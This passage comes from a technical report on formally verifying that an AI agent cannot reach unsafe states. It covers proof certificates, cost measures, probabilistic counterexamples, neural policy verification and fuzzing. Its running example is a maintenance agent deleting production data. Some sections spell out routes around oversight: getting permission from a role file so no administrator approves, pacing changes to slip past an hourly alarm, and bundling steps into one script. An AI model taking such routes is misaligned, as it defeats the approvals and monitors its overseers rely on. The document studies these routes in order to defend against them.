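- it contains the start state with cost 0;
- no action within the cost bound leads out of it;
- it contains no goal state with a cost below B.

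The function L defines such a set, which contains all pairs with x + L(s) ≥ L(s₀). Each action adds its cost to x and lowers L(s) by at most that cost, so x + L(s) never decreases. The bound is strict, so a certificate for B = 5 excludes sequences that cost less than 5.

The set and the proofs of the three conditions are written as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of true-or-false variables, with true counting as 1. A proof derives new inequalities from old ones by simple rules, such as adding two of them, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. An existing program, VeriPB, checks each step without relying on the planner's search having been correct.

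To produce the certificate, A\* writes a proof log as it runs. For each expanded state, it records that the agent cannot reach that state at a cost below g. For each state still in the queue, the log also needs a proof from the heuristic that any route through that state to a goal costs at least B. Dold and colleagues show how to produce these proofs for pattern databases, which are tables of distances in a smaller model, and for a heuristic called h^max. They conclude from analysing the algorithm, not from timing it, that logging slows the search by at most a constant factor. That factor could still be large in practice.

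Measurements from related kinds of solver show how much the time needed for proof logging and checking can vary. For SAT solvers, *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) puts logging at about 10% of solving time or less, and checking at up to about 10 times the solving time. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), logging added a median of 19% to solving time, but in 10% of cases the solver took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking took a median of 42.94 times the solving time, which the researchers consider too slow for practical use. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median logging overhead of 10.7% and a median checking time of 5.88 times the solving time. The logs also revealed that Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimiser, had wrongly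 reported a solution as optimal nine times, on four problems.

The theory behind the certificates can contain mistakes. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a public archive of machine-checked proofs, formalises the results of Dold and colleagues in the proof assistant Isabelle. Its author produced the proofs largely with language models, including Claude Fable 5. Isabelle checks every step, so this matters little for the proofs' validity, but a person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorems match the original paper.

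*LeanPlan* (2026) uses language models to write heuristics. These come with proofs, in another proof assistant called Lean, that they satisfy the same kind of conditions as L. Compiling the planner does not check the proofs, so a user has to check them separately.

A certificate proves something only about the model it refers to. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, translate planning problems with timed actions into a form that a model checker can handle. They point out that a certificate for the translated problem proves nothing about the original unless the translation is correct. For an AI agent, the step from the finite model to the real system also needs its own proof.

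### Why the proof can be out of reach

A model with n true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so each additional fact can double the work. In 1994, Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for models written as preconditions and effects. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable using memory polynomial in the input size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known algorithm solves them in polynomial time in every case, and most researchers believe that none exists.

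Wang and Abdulaziz note that a certificate, or proof, of unsolvability or optimality can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP equals PSPACE. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. If every unsolvable planning problem had such a proof, all of PSPACE would lie in NP, which few researchers expect.

These are worst-case results, and many models are easier. If no action removes a fact and no precondition requires a fact to be absent, a program can apply every available action until nothing new becomes true. This procedure determines in polynomial time whether a flagged state is reachable, although finding the cheapest sequence is still NP-hard. Even a model with many states can have a one-line proof, as the permanent lock shows.

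### Reductions that keep the minimum

A search can skip sequences and still be exhaustive if there is a proof that the skipped ones don't affect the answer.

Symmetry can reduce the number of states the program has to search. Suppose the agent maintains 20 identical servers. Each has its own lock and write permission, and so four possible conditions, which gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If the servers are interchangeable, only the number in each condition matters, and there are 1,771 possibilities. The program can keep one state from each group of equivalent states because all the states in a group have the same remaining cost. This works only if swapping two servers preserves the transitions, costs and flags. If only one server holds production data, the program must not swap it with the others.

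Partial-order reduction avoids trying the same actions in different orders. In the maintenance model, the agent can move `enter` to the beginning of any unsafe sequence without affecting the other actions, and can then move `unlock` to second place. The program can therefore ignore every other action in the first two steps, so it visits 8 states instead of 14 and still finds the minimum cost.

When actions have costs, the reduced search must keep a cheapest sequence that reaches a flagged state, not just any such sequence. If the program considered only ask once it had entered and unlocked, it would find an unsafe sequence that costs 9 and miss the one that costs 5. To preserve the minimum cost, it is enough that, from every unflagged state that can lead to a flagged one, some cheapest continuation with the fewest actions can be reordered to start with an action the program keeps, without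 changing any action's cost. After that action, the same condition applies to the rest of the sequence, which is one action shorter, so the reduced search still finds the minimum.

A proof log may not cover reductions that use symmetry to shrink the formula. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) gives machine-checkable proofs that no smaller program exists for certain calculations. Its formula uses a symmetry argument to exclude some programs while keeping at least one smallest program. The machine-checked proof shows that the reduced formula has no solution, but not that the reduction was valid. VeriPB's proof format can include such arguments.

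### Shortcuts that can lose a sequence

Other ways of saving time or memory can discard the only unsafe sequence within the bound. In lossy state hashing, the program stores a short code for each visited state instead of the state itself. If a new state has the same code as an earlier one, the program treats it as already visited and never expands it. For a search the size of Wang's crystal puzzle, with about 1.86 billion states, random 64-bit codes would give about a 9% chance of at least one collision. A collision does no harm if the lost state isn't needed for an unsafe sequence, but the program can't determine whether it is. The program can avoid this problem by storing the full states, using the codes only to look them up, and then comparing the states themselves.

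Beam search keeps only a fixed number of promising states at each step. Suppose a request costs 6, B = 8, and the program keeps one state per step, preferring those that meet the most conditions for deletion. At the first step, enter and ask tie, and the program arbitrarily picks ask. It continues with enter and unlock, which brings the cost to 8. Every further action would exceed the bound, so the queue is empty and the program reports that no unsafe sequence exists, although there is one that costs 5.

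A search that times out doesn't establish whether an unsafe sequence exists within its bound, but completed searches that found nothing at smaller bounds still rule out unsafe sequences within those bounds. If an A\* search with an admissible heuristic is interrupted, the lowest f in its queue is a lower bound on the cost of any unsafe sequence.

An independent check of the certificate can catch a search that has dropped an unsafe sequence. For the beam search with B = 8, the formula for L gives 9 at the start and 0 in the state after load, which the program never kept. The load action costs 1, so the certificate would require 9 ≤ 1 + 0, which is false, and the checker rejects it.

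## What action costs stand for, and when counting actions misleads

A certificate for B = 4 proves that every unsafe sequence in the model costs more than 4. How reassuring this is depends on what the costs measure. If they stand for hours and somebody inspects the servers every four hours, the agent cannot delete the data between two inspections. If they count actions, a fast agent may need only a few seconds to delete it.

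### What a cost can measure

| Measure | Cost of an action | Safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | Can the agent do harm before a limit on its number of actions stops it? |
| Time | the shortest time it can take | Can the agent do harm before the next inspection? |
| Money | the lowest price it can have | Can the agent do harm within its spending limit? |
| Permissions | 1 if it gains a new access right, otherwise 0 | How many access rights does the agent have to gain? |
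| Human approvals | 1 if a person has to agree, otherwise 0 | Can the agent do harm without anyone's agreement? |
| Improbability | −log of its probability | How likely is the most probable unsafe sequence? |

The sequence with the lowest total can change depending on what is counted. The maintenance agent's shortest way to delete the data takes four actions, including a request to an administrator. Another route takes five actions but needs no human approvals, because the agent gets permission from the role file instead. A company that relies on its administrators to stop the agent should worry about the longer route.

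The table gives the shortest time and the lowest price because a negative result in the model applies to the real system only if no action costs more in the model than in reality.

None of these measures describes how bad the harm is. If the analyst marks both the loss of a log file and the loss of the production data as unsafe, the search returns the lowest-cost sequence that causes either one, so harms of different severity need separate searches.

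### When every action can cost 1

Unit cost is exactly right if the real limit is a number of steps, for example because a framework halts the agent after 20 actions. For any other measure it is an approximation, and its error depends on how much the actions differ. Let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest cost of any action, and let n\* be the number of actions in the shortest unsafe sequence. Every unsafe sequence has at least n\* actions, and one has exactly n\*, so

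n\* · c_min ≤ C\* ≤ n\* · c_max.

The sequence that breadth-first search returns therefore costs at most c_max/c_min times the minimum. If every action takes between 10 and 11 seconds, that sequence takes at most 10% longer than the fastest unsafe one, so counting actions is good enough for most purposes.

In the maintenance example with a request cost of 6, the ratio is 6, so n\* = 4 implies only that the minimum cost lies between 4 and 24. Like breadth-first search, a search limited to four steps returns the sequence of cost 9 and misses the one of cost 5. Adding a budget of 8 makes the result more misleading, because the program then discards the four-action sequence for its cost and the five-action sequence for its length, and reports that it found nothing. An analyst could easily mistake this for proof that no attack fits the budget.

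A program can search in order of length and still find the cheapest sequence if it also tracks the real costs. Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2010), in *Cost Based Search Considered Harmful*, call this size-based branch-and-bound. Whenever the program finds an unsafe sequence, it continues only along routes that cost less than the best sequence so far. In the example, it finds the four-action sequence, which costs 9, then the five-action sequence, which costs 5, and stops once no cheaper route remains. It must store the cheapest route to each state instead of the first one it finds. Otherwise, it could keep a route to "inside, permitted and loaded" that includes the request and costs 8, and ignore the one through the role file, which costs 3.

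### How cheap actions can trap a search

Searching in order of cost avoids these errors but can take far longer. Cushing and colleagues show this with a counter that has k binary digits, starts at 0 and has to reach 2ᵏ − 2. Each action adds or subtracts 1 and costs 1, except that wrapping around between 0 and the highest number, 2ᵏ − 1, costs 2ᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 20, the target is 1,048,574. The program can reach it by adding 1 that many times, or by subtracting 1 twice at a total cost of 524,289. Breadth-first search finds the two-action solution almost immediately. Dijkstra's algorithm first works through more than 524,000 states, because adding 1 has such a low cost.

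Something similar could happen with the maintenance agent if it can also create any of 30 scratch folders, at a cost of 0.01 each, and the model has a fact for each folder. The agent can then reach more than a billion combinations of folders at a cost of 0.30 or less. Dijkstra's algorithm expands all of them before it expands any state in which the agent has entered the production directory, because entering costs 1. The best remedy here is to leave the folders out of the model, since they don't affect the deletion.

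A heuristic helps only if its error is small compared with the smallest action cost. The lock-free model's estimate at the start is too low by 1, which equals the total cost of 100 actions at 0.01 each, so A\* would also go through every combination of folders.

Wilt and Ruml (2011), in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs*, turn this observation into a bound. Suppose the heuristic is too low by e at some state that A\* expands, and b actions of cost δ are available there and in every state that follows. Each of these actions adds δ to the cost so far. If the heuristic can't change by more than an action's cost, it adds at most another δ, so f rises by at most 2δ per action. The agent can therefore take about e/2δ cheap actions before f exceeds the cost of the best solution, and the queue receives at least

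b^(e/2δ)

extra states. With e = 1, δ = 0.01 and b = 2, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The bound assumes that these actions keep leading to new states. If many sequences lead to the same state, as with the folders, the number of distinct states limits the damage.

Wilt and Ruml measured the effect on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle by changing only the cost of moving each tile. A search failed if it used up 8 GB of memory.

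| Cost of moving tile t | Highest cost divided by lowest | Failed A\* searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% |
| √t | 3.9 | 48% |
| 1/t | 15 | 66% |

On a pancake-sorting puzzle, A\* needed 69 expansions when every flip cost 1. It needed 3,711 when each flip cost the sum of the numbers on the pancakes it turned, so that costs ranged from 3 to 55.

If any solution will do, ordering the search by length is often faster than ordering it by cost. In deliberately small tests, Cushing and colleagues ran variants of a planner on a few travel problems in which boarding a plane costs much less than flying it. With three cities, the variant guided by plan length scored 43.7% on a competition measure of plan quality, and the one guided by cost scored 33.3%. In *Speedy versus Greedy Search*, Wilt and Ruml report that estimating the number of remaining steps generally gives better results than estimating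 the remaining cost.

*Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (2014) lists the conditions for this advantage. High-cost actions must make up a reasonable share of the solutions, costs must differ greatly, there must be few routes to the same state, and no other part of the program must already correct for the difference in costs. *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* adds that assigning costs to actions at random does not typically produce a trap, because a trap needs a huge connected region of low-cost actions. A planner that does well on random graphs may therefore still get stuck on a model of a real system.

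For a negative result, search order makes no difference. Cushing and colleagues imagine a problem whose best solution has 10 actions and whose second-best has 1,000. Finding the 10-action solution should take time exponential in 10. Proving that it is the cheapest means ruling out the 1,000-action one, which in general takes time exponential in 1,000. To prove that no dangerous sequence fits within B, an analyst must search every detour that does.

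### Actions that cost nothing

When the cost is the number of human approvals, every action in the maintenance model except ask costs 0. The agent can reach 10 of the 14 states, including a flagged one, at cost 0. Dijkstra's algorithm ranks these states equally, so it may return a needlessly long sequence. For example, if the agent could also leave the directory, "enter, leave, enter" would cost the same as "enter".

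The program solves this by recording a pair of numbers, (approvals, actions), for each route. It compares approvals first and uses the number of actions only to break ties. The route through the role file has the pair (0, 5) and the one through the request has (1, 4), so the program chooses the first. Every action increases the pair, so going round a loop always makes a route worse. The result is the shortest of the sequences with the fewest approvals.

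The simpler-looking solution of adding a tiny cost, such as 0.001, to every free action changes the answer if a free sequence is long enough. At 0.001 per action, a sequence of 1,500 free actions costs 1.5, which is more than a short sequence that needs an approval. The bound B must also allow for the added cost, or the search may discard a sequence that needs no approval.

### Costs that do not add up

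All the search methods so far keep only the cheapest known route to each state. This works if the cost of continuing depends only on the state. If it also depends on how the agent got there, the program may discard a route that costs more up to that state but less overall.

Permissions are a common example because an agent often obtains one once and uses it many times. Suppose there are two production directories, no role file, and one request of cost 6 that covers both. The agent must enter, unlock and delete each directory at a cost of 3, so destroying both costs 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. A model without the fact *permitted* might instead add 6 for permission at every deletion, for a total of 18. A search with B = 15 would then find nothing, although the agent can destroy both directories at a cost of 12. Keeping *permitted* as a fact and adding the cost of permission only when the agent takes the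 ask action gives the right total.

If a budget refills, the state has to track it with a number rather than a yes-or-no fact. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if the agent makes more than two changes in one clock hour. A search with B = 2 finds no unsafe sequence, but the agent can enter, unlock, wait for the next hour, ask and delete without setting off the alarm. The author has to add r, the number of changes left in the current hour, to the state. Each change lowers r by 1 and is unavailable when r = 0, and waiting sets r back to 2. The model then has up to 14 × 3 = 42 states.

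A resource with a capacity of R units multiplies the number of states by up to R + 1, and two resources with capacities R and S multiply it by up to (R + 1)(S + 1). The program can avoid some of this growth by discarding a route to a state if another route there costs no more and leaves at least as much of each resource. This is sound as long as having more of a resource never prevents an action.

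The same technique answers questions with two limits, such as what the agent can do for the least money with at most one approval. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, point out that finding a cheapest path under even one additional resource limit is NP-complete. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every action uses the same amount of the resource, as with a limit on the number of steps. The difference arises because a limit on steps never has to exceed the number of states minus one, while a spending limit of a million cents can require a million copies of each state.

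When agents work in parallel, the total cost of their actions in hours can exceed the elapsed time. Suppose two copies of the maintenance agent share one account, and each action takes an hour, except for the request, which takes six. In the first hour, one copy enters while the other loads the role file. In the second, one unlocks while the other applies the file, and in the third, one of them deletes. The data are gone after three hours, although the actions take five hours in total. A search that adds up the hours and finds no unsafe sequence for B = 4 therefore doesn't show whether two agents can finish within four hours.

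A model that measures elapsed time must use joint actions, in which each agent acts or waits. If actions take different amounts of time, the state must also record how long each unfinished action has left. This brings back free actions, because an agent can do something useless while another is busy without delaying the end of the sequence. Wilt and Ruml report that Benton and colleagues found that planners minimising total time had to expand large parts of the regions of states connected by free actions.

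### Large actions and long runs

A language-model agent with a tool for running code can run thousands of operations in one call. Suppose it writes a script that enters the directory, unlocks it, loads and applies the role file, and deletes the data. If the cost counts tool calls, running the script takes the agent from the start state to a flagged state at a cost of 1. The six-action model has no transition for this script, so its finding that every unsafe sequence has at least four actions does not hold for this agent. Adding the missing transition lowers the minimum to 1.

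The danger is the same, and only the author's division of the agent's behaviour into actions has changed. Splitting enter into "open a connection" and "log in" would increase the minimum just as arbitrarily. Other measures depend less on this division. Like the five separate actions, the script needs no approvals, and the author can measure its running time. An action count has a stable meaning only if the list of actions is fixed and the agent can't combine them into new ones.

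Bounds on the number of steps also have to match how long agents work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this indirectly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks.

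In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and finds that models are weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

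The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks, but even the company data he prefers involve tasks of several hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

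No formula converts these hours into a number of actions. An agent may finish a task that takes a human 12 hours in much less time, and it may use few calls or many. Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nor does a time horizon limit how long an agent can act, since an agent that is failing at its task can still delete the data.

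An analyst who needs a step bound should take it from the agent's logs or from a limit that the software enforces. An agent that makes one call every 30 seconds makes 960 calls in eight hours. If every call counts as a step, a search to depth 20 covers only the first ten minutes. But the model leaves out calls that only read files, so if most calls are of this kind, the full run may correspond to a sequence of five actions in the model. If the agent can run indefinitely, proving that it can never leave a set of safe states is better than any bound on steps.

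### Turning probability into a cost

The costs so far describe what an agent could do. A cost can also reflect what the agent is likely to do, if the analyst knows how often its policy chooses each action. Han and Katoen (2007) showed in *Counterexamples in probabilistic model checking* that finding the most probable path to a bad state is then a shortest path problem.

Their models are Markov chains, in which the current state alone determines the probability of each next state. If a sequence's actions have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the agent carries out the whole sequence with probability P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

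−log P = (−log p₁) + (−log p₂) + … + (−log pₙ).

A larger P gives a smaller −log P, so the most probable sequence has the lowest total. Probabilities are at most 1, so no cost is negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm applies. An action that the agent is certain to take costs 0.

Suppose the maintenance agent takes each available action with the probability below and otherwise stops. At the start, for example, it can enter, ask or load, so it stops with probability 1 − 0.5 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.29. The costs use base-2 logarithms, so each halving of the probability adds 1 to the cost.

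| Action | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| enter | 0.5 | 1 |
| unlock | 0.5 | 1 |
| ask | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| load | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| apply | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| delete | 0.5 | 1 |

The sequence enter, unlock, ask, delete has probability 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.00125 and costs 9.64. The sequence enter, unlock, load, apply, delete has probability 0.01 and costs 6.64. The longer sequence is eight times as likely, so a search for the fewest actions would again wrongly return the shorter one.

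Han and colleagues extend this to paths with a limited number of steps. Dijkstra's algorithm can then fail, because the most probable route to an intermediate state may use too many steps. They instead use the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which computes the most probable path of at most one step to every state, then of at most two steps, and so on. Its running time is proportional to h · m, where h is the step limit and m is the number of transitions.

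The probabilities come from recorded runs, so an action that never occurred gets an estimate of 0 and an infinite cost, which removes the transition from the model. For a safety search, the analyst should use the highest probability consistent with the data. If the agent never asked in 1,000 independent visits to a state, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.3%, which gives a cost of about 8.4.

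### Why the most probable sequence understates the risk

Suppose the company accepts at most a 5% chance of losing the data. A sequence has a probability of at least 5% exactly when its cost is at most −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32. A search with this bound finds no unsafe sequence, because the lowest-cost one has a cost of 6.64. But the agent can carry out the role-file route in six orders, each with a probability of 1%, for a total of 6%. The three orderings that use only the request add 0.375%, and the 12 in which the agent asks and also loads the role file add 0.3%. The agent therefore deletes the data with a probability of 6.675%, which is above the company's limit.

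A counterexample to a probability limit is therefore a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014, *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*). Han and colleagues find the smallest such set by adding paths, from most to least probable, until the total exceeds the limit. In the example, this takes all six orderings of the role-file route, because five of them add up to exactly 5%, which does not exceed the limit.

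*Counterexample Generation for Discrete-time Markov Chains using Bounded Model Checking* (Wimmer, Braitling and Becker, 2009) describes how to collect the paths with a SAT solver. Each time the solver finds a path to a bad state, the program adds a condition that excludes this path and runs the solver again. When no paths of the current length remain, the program searches for longer ones. The solver ignores the probabilities, so the set can be larger than necessary. For the maintenance agent, the search would start with the three improbable four-action sequences and need between 8 and 20 sequences for their combined probability to exceed 5%.

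Loops make the number of paths infinite. Suppose the agent also has a 0.2 probability of reading a file at the start, and reading leaves it in the same state. It can then read any number of files before doing anything else. Wimmer and colleagues combine these variants into one path marked with a loop. For a loop of probability q, the variants together have 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) times the probability of the path without the loop. Here the factor is 1.25, so each ordering of the role-file route has a probability of 1.25% instead of 1%.

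Even without loops, the sets can be too large to list. Han and colleagues found that the number of paths in a counterexample can grow double-exponentially with the parameters of a protocol for electing a leader among computers in a ring, such as the number of computers. They describe such sets with regular expressions, short patterns that each stand for many paths.

The gap between the probability of the most likely harmful sequence and the total probability of harm grows with the length of the run. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing harm at each step and otherwise carries on with its work, the most likely harmful sequence is to do harm at the first step, with a probability of 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps, the total probability of harm is about 63%.

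A program can compute the total without listing any paths. The probability of harm from a state is the sum, over the available actions, of each action's probability times the probability of harm from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations for the maintenance agent yields the same 6.675%. The solution does not show which paths lead to harm. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that model checkers can give wrong results because they usually solve the equations with rounded numbers. A list of paths shows which ones contribute most, and anyone can add up their probabilities with exact fractions.

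## Searching only what a learned control policy would do

The agent in the last example chose its actions at random, with known probabilities. In a trained control policy, a neural network usually scores each action based on the observed state, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The search then has only one action to follow in each state. If five actions are available at every step, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences of ten actions, but only one run is left once the analyst fixes the policy, the start state and the outcome of every action.

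Even when a learned policy network chooses each action, the search has to cover every possible starting state, every possible outcome of an action, and every disturbance, such as a sensor error, that might change the network's choice.

Suppose the maintenance agent's network never picks ask or load. Apply works only with the role file in memory, so the agent never gets permission, and without permission it cannot delete the data. It can reach only three of the 14 states: the start, inside with the lock on, and inside with the lock off. A program can prove that this agent never reaches a flagged state by running the network in just these three states.

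The proof depends on the start state. If an earlier job left the role file in memory, the agent could enter, unlock, apply and delete without asking or loading. The program would have to run the network in those states too.

The proof also stops applying when the network changes. After further training, the network might pick load once the lock is off. The agent would then be in a state the program never checked, and if the network then picked apply and delete, the data would be gone after five actions. The analyst therefore has to repeat the search after every update. A "no" to the controller question, such as the one for the model with a permanent lock, would still be correct after retraining because it holds for every policy.

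Some properties can be checked without a search. Marzari and colleagues describe step-wise verification, which checks single decisions and leaves out the environment. For example, a standard neural network verifier can prove that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never picks "forward" for any sensor noise within a given bound. This works when the analyst can say in advance which action is wrong in which state. It cannot settle whether an agent is safe when it loads a role file, because loading the file is harmless unless the agent later uses it to delete something.

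### Adding the network to the abstraction

A network often reads details that the finite model leaves out. Suppose the maintenance agent's network also reads u, the percentage of the disk that is full, which stays constant during a run. The agent enters and unlocks at any u. It then loads the role file only if u > 95, applies the file whenever it is in memory, and deletes only if u < 60. In all other cases it stops. This agent never deletes the data, because no value of u leads it to both load and delete. But the 14-state model doesn't include u, so a program can't run the network from a model state alone.

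Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, solve this with policy predicate abstraction. As in ordinary predicate abstraction, each model state stands for all real states that agree on a list of true-or-false statements. The difference lies in the transitions. The model has a transition from Q to Q′ under action a only if there are real states s and s′ such that

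- s belongs to Q and s′ belongs to Q′;
- action a can lead from s to s′;
- the network picks a in s.

An SMT solver searches for such a pair, using a formula that includes the network's calculations. In the example, it finds no u for which the network picks ask, so the model has no ask transitions. It does find a u for which the network picks load, such as u = 96.

Every real run of the policy has a counterpart in this model, so if the model has no path to a flagged state, the policy is safe. The solver calls can take a lot of computation, because each may have to analyze the whole network. Vinzent and colleagues first run relaxed tests, which are easier versions of the same question. If the easier version has no solution, the transition does not exist and the program can skip the full call. They found that the method needed these shortcuts to be practical. With them, it could outperform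 both listing states one by one and checking runs of bounded length.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out several limits. The method needs access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. Most of the shortcuts work only for networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An analyst also had to supply the list of statements by hand.

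*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this last step with counterexample-guided refinement, which uses spurious sequences to find the missing statements. Holding the policy fixed creates a new kind of spurious sequence. In the example, the model contains the path enter, unlock, load, apply, delete. Each transition is possible from some real state, but the network chooses load only when the disk is more than 95% full and delete only when it is less than 60% full. The real system allows all five actions, but the network would never choose them all in one run.

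Adding the statement "u > 95" removes the path. When u > 95, the network may load but never deletes. Otherwise, it never loads, so the agent never gets permission. The refined model has no path to a flagged state, which proves that the policy is safe for every u.

In the 2023 experiments, this was the only approach that proved policies safe. It also had significant advantages over giving the whole problem, including the network, to the model checker nuXmv.

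### When actions can go wrong

Even a fixed policy can produce many different runs if the equipment is unreliable. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) covers controllers whose actions sometimes fail. For instance, an action may have no effect, or the equipment may carry it out twice. The analyst specifies the probability of each fault, and the program computes an upper limit on the probability that the system fails within k steps.

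The state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, so there are infinitely many possible start states. The program divides them into boxes, each covering a range of values for every quantity, and splits each box into parts in which the network picks the same action throughout. Since a real state could lie in any part, the program uses the highest failure probability among the parts as the upper limit for the whole box. If a box has two parts, one with a failure probability of at most 2% and the other at most 5%, its limit is 5%. The true probability can be lower than this limit but never higher, and smaller boxes give tighter limits.

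Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and controlling a pendulum. The guarantee covers only the first k steps and only the faults that the analyst's model includes.

### The least noise that causes a failure

Sensor errors can make a network pick an action that it would otherwise avoid. If x is the true state and δ is the error in the reading, the system moves from step t to step t + 1 according to

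xₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ, π(xₜ + δₜ)),

where π is the policy and E gives the effect of an action. The network sees the wrong state, but its action affects the true one. An exhaustive search can find the smallest error size Δ that is enough to cause a failure, where Δ is the largest error at any step of the run.

In this search, an error affects the system only by changing which action the network chooses. From a single start state, with m possible actions and no other uncertainty, there are therefore at most mᵏ different runs of k steps, however many errors are possible. The program builds a tree of these runs with one branch for each action, so it doesn't have to divide the state space into boxes.

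The program uses a neural network verifier to find how much noise a branch needs. The verifier determines whether any error up to a given size makes the network pick the action, by splitting the range of possible readings into parts where the network behaves differently. The program repeats this with larger or smaller sizes until it narrows down the threshold.

It then searches the tree much like Dijkstra's algorithm, always expanding the state that needs the least noise. It now ranks a run by its largest error instead of by a sum. For example, a run that needs errors of 0.4% and 0.3% of the sensor's range at two different steps ranks ahead of a run that needs a single error of 0.5%, because its largest error is 0.4%. The proof for Dijkstra's algorithm still works because adding a step never lowers the largest error. If the program stops early, no failure is possible within the step limit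 at noise below the lowest level still in the queue.

With no noise, this search answers the policy question. With unlimited noise, the network can be made to pick any action it would pick for some reading, so the search comes close to answering the controller question. Between these extremes, Δ measures how far the policy is from failing.

The search has produced results for four systems. For a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, errors of 0.63% of each sensor's range were enough to cause a collision. This search ran backwards from possible collisions, because there are far fewer of them than safe starting positions. For a controller that joins another aircraft in formation, the smallest errors that caused a failure were 7.1%, or less than 100 feet in position. A simulated moon lander crashed from many start states even with no sensor errors. No failure in any of the four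 systems came from an error at just one step.

On the fourth system, the cart with the pole, the search found a failure at 1.6% noise within 15 steps. Three attack methods that offer no guarantee first succeeded at 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%. An analyst who used only the weakest of these would have overestimated the tolerable noise by a factor of about nine.

The guarantee covers one start state, a limited number of steps, and networks that choose from a short list of actions. To cover many start states, the program can sample them and use the results to decide which to try next, but this may miss the worst one. In the aircraft example, the worst start state found by sampling had a threshold of 0.65%, while the actual worst had a threshold of 0.63%. The results do not automatically transfer to similar controllers. A second version of the formation controller could set its controls to any value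 instead of choosing from a list. The same errors brought the aircraft closer together under that version but never caused a collision.

### Fuzzing as the incomplete alternative

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on many varied inputs to provoke failures. For a control policy, the inputs are usually start states. A fuzzer only has to run the policy in a simulator, so it works with large networks and with environments that have no formal model. But finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

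A well-known example is MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022. It keeps a pool of start states and repeatedly picks one, changes it slightly, and runs the agent from the changed state. It favours start states where small changes greatly affect the agent's reward. It adds the changed state to the pool if the agent did worse than before, or if the run passed through states unlike those in earlier runs. The second condition, called coverage guidance, was the method's main innovation.

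Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, report that this rule did not help. They found serious errors in the original code, one of which put the final states of runs into the pool instead of the start states. They rewrote the program and tested it on seven tasks, with 5,000 runs per task. With or without coverage guidance, it found more failures than random testing on six of them. But the version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the guided version on every task, and 175% more on aircraft collision avoidance. Computing coverage also more than doubled the running time on every task except a driving simulator.

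The exception among the seven tasks was landing a spacecraft on the moon, where neither version did better than random testing. This was also the hardest task, because the policy failed from only about 0.5% of start states. These states were unevenly spread, so a good fuzzer should have been able to focus on the regions where they were common.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing. The tasks were driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving in a simulated city. The tested networks had about 134,000 to 1.5 million weights. The table gives the average number of different failures each method found in 12 hours.

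| Method | Hill | Walking | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

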